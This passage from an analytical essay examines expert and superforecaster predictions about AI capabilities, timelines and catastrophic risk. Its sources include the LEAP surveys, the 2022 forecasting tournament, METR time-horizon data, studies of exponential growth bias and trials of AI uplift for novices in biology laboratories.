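| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 for 2030 and by five for the later dates. Under rapid progress, the typical expert attributes to AI about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe this large, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk mainly because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

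The fivefold difference can't be attributed to speed alone, because a world in which AI had advanced that quickly might also have fiercer competition between countries or looser regulation, and the experts may have allowed for this.

Combining the two columns into one overall figure requires knowing how likely each scenario is. LEAP asked a question in 2025 that seemed to measure this, and the Institute at first reported the answers as those probabilities.

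### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

The survey described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Institute first reported these answers as the chances of rapid and slow progress, but they are predicted shares of votes. A predicted share can differ from a probability, just as a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win.

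The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. Take an expert who thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, she expects 20% of them to say so anyway. The average of the two shares, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

That is her best answer if the Institute scores her by the square of her error, as titotal says it does. If it used the size of her error without squaring it, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case, and neither method gives 23%.

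It is even harder to work backwards from the panel's average answer of 23% to how likely panellists thought rapid progress was. If every panellist had made her assumptions about the vote and answered exactly what the question asked, that average would imply that they saw only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. If they all trusted the panel to vote unanimously and correctly, it would imply 23%. Some panellists probably ignored the part about votes and gave their own probability. One superforecaster on the panel said publicly that he had done this, and he is unlikely to have been the only one, because the description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages.

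Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, first noticed the problem. After an exchange with titotal, the Institute corrected both the report and the launch post to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, defended the design. He argued that nobody can score a person's private view of whether progress was "rapid", whereas the panel's vote will be on record. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. Both points are fair, and titotal accepted that the rest of the report stands. But titotal suggested asking people directly for their probability and asking about the vote separately, so that there is still something to score. That seems better than the original design.

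The correction doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections, that the "slow" scenario is already ambitious. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who expected even slower progress had no option for it, although they could still choose "slow" as the best match. If the ninth wave used the same scenarios, its 2% risk of catastrophe under slow progress applies to a world where AI still advances considerably.

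Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also criticized LEAP's summaries, objecting to a blog post that described superforecasters as "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability. Good Judgment supplied the panel's superforecasters and has a commercial interest in their reputation, so it is not a neutral critic. But its advice to read the full report before quoting the summary applies to the scenario question too.

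### When experts expect AGI

LEAP's question about AGI also depends on a vote, but this vote causes fewer problems. The experts' 80% is a probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This can differ from the probability of AGI itself, because the panel may recognise AGI late or declare it too early. For example, an expert who expected AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it had arrived, should have answered 2050.

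The Forecasting Research Institute reports the same 80% for superforecasters. Their median year is 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The table compares these figures with forecasts from Metaculus and from AI Impacts, the research group that produced *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Who | When asked | What has to exist | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
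| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" that passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
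| Metaculus users | July 2026 | A "general AI system" that passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |

Most of the spread in the last column comes from the third. A system could pass every test on Metaculus's list and still be unable to replace a good accountant or lawyer, so the same person could sensibly answer 2032 to Metaculus's question and 2050 to LEAP's.

The AI Impacts dates are harder to defend. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation too. The researchers surveyed evidently didn't reason this way, perhaps because "task" brings to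 mind something short and well defined, such as translating a page, while "occupation" brings to mind a head teacher dealing with an angry parent. Both questions concern when machines will be capable of the work, so the gap between the answers doesn't show how long the effects of a capability will take to arrive.

High-level machine intelligence is in most ways a tougher standard than LEAP's AGI, because it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. One would expect it to come later, yet the researchers' date of 2047 is slightly earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050, so definitions don't explain all the differences between forecasts. Allowing for the experts' 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century would widen the gap. The two groups also contain different people, who answered about three years apart, and LEAP requires a commercial product and a majority vote.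 Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so the three-year gap between the forecasts means very little.

LEAP's experts put the overall chance of AGI by 2039 at about one in five, which doesn't support the common belief that experts think AGI is imminent. The company heads who speak of 2026 to 2029 are much more optimistic about timing than the middle of the panel. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those respondents may still expect new methods to succeed, and one in five is a substantial chance for an event that could reshape most office work.

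Expert timelines sometimes get longer, contrary to a common belief that they only get shorter. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. But Metaculus forecasts have recently moved later. Sarma and colleagues describe its 2025 forecasts as putting AGI about five years away, or roughly 2030, even for the version that includes robotics. By July 2026, the median for that version was October 2032. The 2025 figure is rounded, so the size of the shift is uncertain. In LEAP's repeated question about AI's importance, 15% of people raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much, so the average can rise steadily even when nearly as many people move down as up.

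### How much experts disagree

Experts also disagree with one another, so it is misleading to speak of "the expert view". A quarter of LEAP's experts forecast that drugs discovered by AI will account for 10% or less of new US drug sales in 2040, and another quarter forecast 50% or more.

LEAP gives little support to the common assumption that computer scientists and company staff expect rapid change while economists are sceptical. *Introducing LEAP* compares the four fields in pairs on every suitable question and finds a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. The excess might reflect a few real differences, but the comparisons overlap too much to be sure, and with around 70 people in most groups the test would miss small differences. One expert may expect five times as much as another, and profession does not explain most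 of that gap.

Experts disagree even more from one survey to another. In the Delphi study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, participants gave estimates in late 2025, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. Assuming nobody adds new safeguards, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. They put the chance from dangerous AI capabilities alone at 21.5%. LEAP's experts gave about a 15.5% chance of an event from any AI cause by 2031, even though their threshold was only 50 deaths. If the 18 risks in the Delphi study were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the combined chance implied by the estimates is lower, but it can't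 be below 21.5%.

Some of that contrast comes from differences in method. The Delphi study also counted harms that are hard to measure, such as the collapse of democratic norms, and that need not happen as a single event. It reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reported medians. Its researchers caution that the numbers summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Even with these differences, it seems very unlikely that the same people would have given both sets of answers.

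O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers who had recently posted AI papers online to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% named an existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. This is compatible with LEAP, because a person who sees a 5% chance of global catastrophe may still worry more about fraud and fake news, which she considers certain. But it does show that people will answer survey questions about catastrophe even if they would not have raised the subject themselves. O'Donovan and colleagues also object more generally to asking AI researchers for predictions, because they think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. LEAP partly addresses this objection by asking for ranges as well as single numbers. Only scoring researchers' forecasts can settle whether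 they have useful knowledge of the future.

### Who answers expert surveys

Most invited experts never reply. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Their final analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. In LEAP, the share of listed experts who had completed a survey by late 2025 ranged from 3.5% in industry to about 8.5% in computer science and economics and 11% in policy. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% after the first wave, then held almost steady.

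The people who reply also differ from those who don't. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of LEAP's respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 14% of the people invited. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Weighting the responses lowers the first group's share to 12% and raises the second's to 16%, close to the targets. But each respondent from a leading company then counts about twice, standing in for colleagues who may have stayed silent because they were too busy or their employer would not have liked their answer.

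Experts who think forecasting AI is futile have little reason to join a panel that asks for forecasts every month. Their absence probably makes expert opinion look more settled than it is. The Delphi study may have missed a different group, since people who consider AI risks trivial are unlikely to work through 24 of them in three rounds.

The superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a major harm event, eight points higher than LEAP's experts. This is partial evidence that the experts' forecast was not high only because worried experts were the ones who replied. Of the 67 superforecasters whom Murphy and colleagues invited, 60 took part, so non-response can hardly have distorted their answers. They also did not need to be interested in AI to become superforecasters.

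## Have forecasts of AI capabilities been too slow?

Since 2021, AI systems have mostly improved on standard tests faster than forecasters expected. Forecasters overestimated some other measures of AI progress, such as the number of research papers. Moving every date in today's forecasts earlier would help only if forecasters were always too slow.

### The 2022 tournament

LEAP is too recent to show whose forecasts are better, but the XPT of 2022 now has some results. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and domain experts, spent four months on questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked in four stages and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write reasons that would improve other people's forecasts.

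By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. Three of these were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems. MATH contains competition problems for talented school pupils, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. Another question was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the chances each group had assigned to what happened.

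| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Neither group did well. Progress in language models lies behind all four outcomes, so they weren't independent. If they had been, the experts' figures would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. If instead the Olympiad gold could only happen along with the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold alone, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The right figure for each group is presumably somewhere between, and the superforecasters' figure is much lower under either assumption.

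The experts may have had an advantage simply because they followed AI news. Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50% in mid-2022, close to the deadline for the tournament's first stage. Steinhardt (2023) suggests in *AI forecasting two years in* that the experts had heard about it in time, while the superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH were far lower. This can't explain the whole gap, because participants could revise their answers until the end of October.

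Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but they captured 0.01 million. On all six of these AI and climate questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field. If so, the experts' better results on AI owe less to insight into AI.

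Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

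But individual participants, unlike their pooled forecasts, didn't clearly beat even the simplest rule, which assumes that nothing will change, or a rule that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even further than forecasters expected, and made up for it on other subjects. Likewise, a forecaster with a good overall record can have a poor one on AI.

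The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-term risks deserve more trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With 38 questions, many unrelated to AI, the tournament could easily have missed a modest link. For now, neither people who fear an AI catastrophe nor people who dismiss the idea can cite the XPT's more accurate forecasters as support.

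More questions will resolve in 2030. The experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. A 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, called this a massive underestimate and predicted that the largest run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025.

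### Earlier contests, and errors in the other direction

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks for the end of June in each of the next four years. For 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far above the range they had thought likely. Progress was also a little faster than they expected on a video recognition test, but slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system can recognise images altered to fool it.

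One of the best-known examples of an overly cautious AI forecast depends on when one result was published. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) notes that the MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

More robust evidence from the same contest comes from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Steinhardt had also paid them to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They gave about a one in four chance that it would be higher than 50.3% by then, and a model reached that level four years early. Hypermind has been criticized because its software limited how uncertain a forecast could be, but that limit can't explain Samotsvety's forecast, because they used a different tool without it.

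Some forecasters adjusted within a year. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The results fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus users did slightly better. Hypermind's participants again greatly underestimated MMLU scores, even though they had an extra month of information. Two benchmarks are too few to rank the forecasters with confidence, but they show that forecasters who underestimate progress one year don't necessarily do so the next.

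The errors also depend on what forecasters try to predict. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear outcomes by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers on various topics. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that.

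Although the forecasts showed no overall bias, on average they were only a little better than spreading the probability evenly over the range of possible answers. Their mean score was 0.70 on a scale where such an even spread scores zero, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers. Forecasts that were too high tended to be much too high, and the outcome was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Prieto also mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 earlier AI questions, which found weak signs that forecasters expected too much progress. So before the recent advances in language models, the usual worry was that AI forecasts expected too much progress, whereas today it is that they expect too little.

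AI researchers have made similar errors. In 2016, AI Impacts asked them when AI would reach various milestones. Their answers were fairly well calibrated overall, but Planned Obsolescence reports that progress was faster than they expected in language and programming and slower in games and robotics. In a second survey, in the summer of 2022, their forecasts were less accurate. They expected it to be years before AI could write a good essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

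### Forecasts since late 2025

In the AI Digest's survey about 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, the median benchmark forecasts were mostly close to the actual results. LEAP's forecasts have been less accurate. In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

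That conclusion relies on very few problems. A reader pointed out in the comments that the hard set had only 15, so a score of 33% means five correct solutions and a forecast of 14% means about two. The best four models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that AI systems had already solved. The forecast was still too low, but solving three more problems than forecast is weak evidence about AI progress in general.

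LEAP's questions about time horizons are more useful because time horizons measure something closer to a job. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives them software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person three hours. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, which exceeded the public's forecast and came close to the other two.

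The Forecasting Research Institute used the same 80% standard when it asked about eight-hour tasks, which the experts expect in 2030 and the public in 2037. The median superforecaster said 2028. These dates look late if the recent trend continues. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes

log₂(8 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 1.37 doublings.

The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimates that METR's 80% horizon has recently doubled every 4.2 months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses an older estimate of seven months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach eight hours about 5.5 months after May 2026, in late October. If it doubles every seven months, it would take 9.6 months, until late February 2027. For the experts' median forecast of 2030 to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about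 three years.

Growth in AI capabilities might slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fit METR's data with an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, and find that the steepest part is already over. They present this as evidence that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast of their own. The Mythos result came about three months later and doubled the 80% horizon, which counts against an early slowdown, though one model isn't enough to establish the shape of the curve. People who follow the subject closely have also been too cautious this year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's mid-January forecast of METR's 50% horizon, which already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

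METR may not be able to tell exactly when a model reaches an 80% time horizon of eight hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its 50% horizon for Mythos was already "at least 16 hours", about five times the 80% figure. If that ratio held, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of at least 40 hours, far above that limit. The 80% figure is less affected by this problem, but METR estimates both figures from the same results, and it has few tasks long enough to show where such a model starts to fail. In a June 2026 post, METR describes its figures for a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. It may therefore be unclear whether LEAP's participants are right about eight hours.

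### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. People tend to underestimate how large such a quantity will become, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. For a 1975 paper, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue a rapidly growing series of numbers, and 90% of them gave less than half the correct value.

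Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe a simple model of how people underestimate exponential growth. In their model, when a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people extend it as if the factor were α × e^(βb), where α is 1 or a little more and β is typically below 0.2. If a series doubles at each step, someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 expects it to grow by only about 15% a step. After five steps, they expect the series to have doubled, when it has actually grown 32-fold.

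The size of the error depends on how the series is presented. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) reports that people misjudged decreasing series much less, and that about a quarter answered correctly in the versions that used numbers. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 paper "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers kept citing it for decades without checking it.

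Researchers tested the bias again during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the evidence for it no longer depends on that paper. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They understated the growth over the period by 46%, even though participants had lived through it and could have seen the figures on the news.

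Two simple changes helped. In one experiment, some participants first read a three-sentence warning about the mistake, which also told them that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely. In another, participants knew the current number of cases and the doubling time, and estimated the number 15 days later. Those who first estimated the number for days 3, 6, 9 and 12 gave final answers 173% higher than those who estimated only day 15. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, found a similarly strong bias among German students in November 2020, eight months into the pandemic, and a short lesson also reduced it.

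How growth is presented also affects how much people underestimate it. The experiment in *Intuition and exponential growth* gave some people a daily growth rate of 26% and others the equivalent doubling time of three days. The correct answer was about a million cases, but the median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. The share of people who showed the bias was 90% in the first group and 67% in the second. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people who saw the data on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line, came close to the correct values for growth. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it in a related experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. More than 80% of the people who had to estimate case numbers thought that others would guess too low, but they guessed too low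 themselves.

Nobody seems to have tested whether this bias affects forecasts of AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth, but offers no experiment. The hypothesis also doesn't fit some of the biggest forecasting errors. The record on MATH stayed at about 7% for more than a year and then jumped to 50%, so forecasters in 2021 had no exponential curve to misread. Benchmark scores also can't grow exponentially for long, because they can't exceed 100%.

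LEAP's time-horizon forecasts allow a rough check. Each group knew that the horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026 and gave a median forecast for December. Someone who assumes linear growth would extend the line through those two points until it reached eight hours.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Straight line reaches 8 hours | Group's forecast for 8 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | July 2028 | 2028 |
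| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | April 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters gave the date that a straight-line extrapolation would produce. The experts and the public gave later dates, so they must have either expected progress to slow down or answered the two questions without comparing them. The near-term forecasts don't look biased in this way. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the older trend. If the experts had kept to that rate, they would have forecast eight hours for September 2027.

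This comparison uses group medians, and individual answers might look different. Still, LEAP could easily test for exponential growth bias with the method that worked for COVID-19, by asking a random half of its participants for the horizon at the end of each year before asking when it will reach eight hours. If their dates were much earlier than the other half's, the bias would be a likely reason for the difference. The earlier dates would not necessarily be more accurate, since the method would also push people towards assuming that growth continues.

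### How much benchmark surprises are worth

Researchers design the benchmarks that forecasters get questions about around tasks that current systems fail, because a test that every system passes is useless for comparing them. These benchmarks are therefore not a random sample of what AI might do. A score that starts at 7% can rise a long way but can hardly fall, and once a benchmark is popular, developers work to raise their scores on it. Forecasters could allow for all this, so it doesn't excuse their errors. Still, because of these effects, large errors on MATH and MMLU don't imply equally large errors about AI in general.

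Scores can also rise faster than ability. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that test questions have turned up in AI models' training data. A model trained on the answers may score well without being able to solve similar problems. The Olympiad result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the Olympiad's organisers set new problems each year. It was also the outcome both groups in the XPT thought least likely. However, Olympiad problems are short and precisely stated and have definite solutions, unlike most tasks in an office or a laboratory.

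The Metaculus tournament seems to support this reply. Benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected while other indicators lagged behind their forecasts, which would happen if AI were getting better at tests faster than it was changing the world. Prieto considers this reading but doubts that all of the other indicators measured AI's effects. Some questions about computing power concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, too early for those models to have affected the economy much.

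## Have forecasts of harm been too slow or too fast?

Hardly any forecasts of serious harm from AI can be checked yet, because most of their deadlines are years away, but researchers can check forecasts of the steps that lead to harm. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in two studies of biological risk and found errors in opposite directions. In the first study, forecasters expected AI to pass a difficult virology test years later than it did. In the second, they expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did.

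### A virology test that AI passed years early

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. Most participants predicted that it would take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about solving problems in laboratory experiments. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. It scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of expert virologists, according to *AI and Biological Risk*. The Institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second ability on its list, answering long-form questions about biological threats.

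The median expert also forecast a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Assuming AI matched the top team by early 2026, the median forecast rose to 1.5%. Together, these figures suggest that the experts gave AI at most about a 20% chance of matching the team by then, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%, and any risk without that capability would make the implied chance lower. This estimate is rough because the figures are medians.

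The experts' forecast does not seem to have risen to 1.5% after AI reached the capability. When the Institute surveyed 77 forecasters for its second study, after o3's result had come out, their median for a nearly identical event in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two samples differ, and some of the 77 may not have known about o3. But a conditional forecast also depends on what else people imagine. Someone who expects a capability in 2033, and has to suppose that it arrives in 2026, may picture a world in which AI is far more advanced in every respect. In this case one model did well on one test, which seems to have alarmed people less.

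Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens won't settle which figure is better. A risk of 0.3% a year means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5% means about one every 67. Ten years without one would be only 1.13 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one, so it would be almost no evidence for the lower figure.

Experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting around their models' safety limits and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

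### A laboratory trial with fewer successes than expected

The virology test measures a model's knowledge, but the risk from a malicious beginner depends on *uplift*, which is how much access to AI raises a person's success at a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of uplift in 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half had the internet but no AI, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed, within eight weeks, three core tasks that together model making a virus.

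In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
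| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Hong and colleagues, who designed the trial, had been about as optimistic as the virologists. When they planned its size, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the forecasters' error. If AI users had a 27% chance of success, we would expect about 21 of the 77 to finish, but only four did. Even if the superforecasters' estimate of 16% were right, the chance of four or fewer successes would be about 0.4%.

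The forecasters may have been less wrong about the effect of AI itself. Their medians imply that AI users would succeed about 2.25 times as often as the other group. So few people in either group finished that the trial's 95% confidence interval is wide. It runs from about a quarter as often to 2.6 times as often, which includes the forecast. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

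Virologists made the least accurate forecasts of the success rates, but they predicted the smallest proportional benefit from AI, a ratio of 1.33. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks in the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' main mistake seems to have been forgetting how hard their daily work is for a beginner. This reading is tentative because there were only 17 virologists and none of the differences between groups of forecasters was statistically significant.

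The superforecasters may also have done well partly because they generally expect less change than experts do. This tendency made their forecasts less accurate on the XPT's AI benchmarks, but it helped them in a trial where almost all the participants failed. One trial isn't enough to tell whether they understood beginners better or just gave lower estimates, as they often do.

The AI users made more progress than their final results suggest. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded in keeping cells alive over several generations, compared with 55.3% of people without AI. Yet they grew less confident during the trial that AI was helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

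### How the result changed estimates of risk

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and asked them again for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately.

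These changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Forecasters who were right about the trial gave similar risk estimates to those who were wrong, much as short-run accuracy in the XPT did not predict people's views on long-run risk. A forecaster worried mainly about trained biologists or laboratory accidents, which also count as human-caused, could reasonably leave her estimate of outbreaks unchanged after learning that beginners struggle in the laboratory.

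When the forecasters were asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of AI users and 5% of the others completed the core tasks, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the AI users succeeded, the estimate was 1.3%. So they expected a fivefold uplift to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

### What the trial can't show about newer models

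The trial began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and participants got GPT-5 partway through. The model that had matched expert virologists on a written test was among those that failed to produce a clear benefit in the laboratory, so it is hard to argue that the first study simply used better AI than the second. But the trial didn't measure how much a 2026 model would help, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with one. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

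AI users had particular trouble with one task because the models often gave them incorrect information, which newer models may do less often. People may also get better at using AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI substantially improved beginners' performance on written biology tasks, and they passed the expert standard on several. But the models alone often did better still, so the beginners evidently weren't using everything the models could offer.

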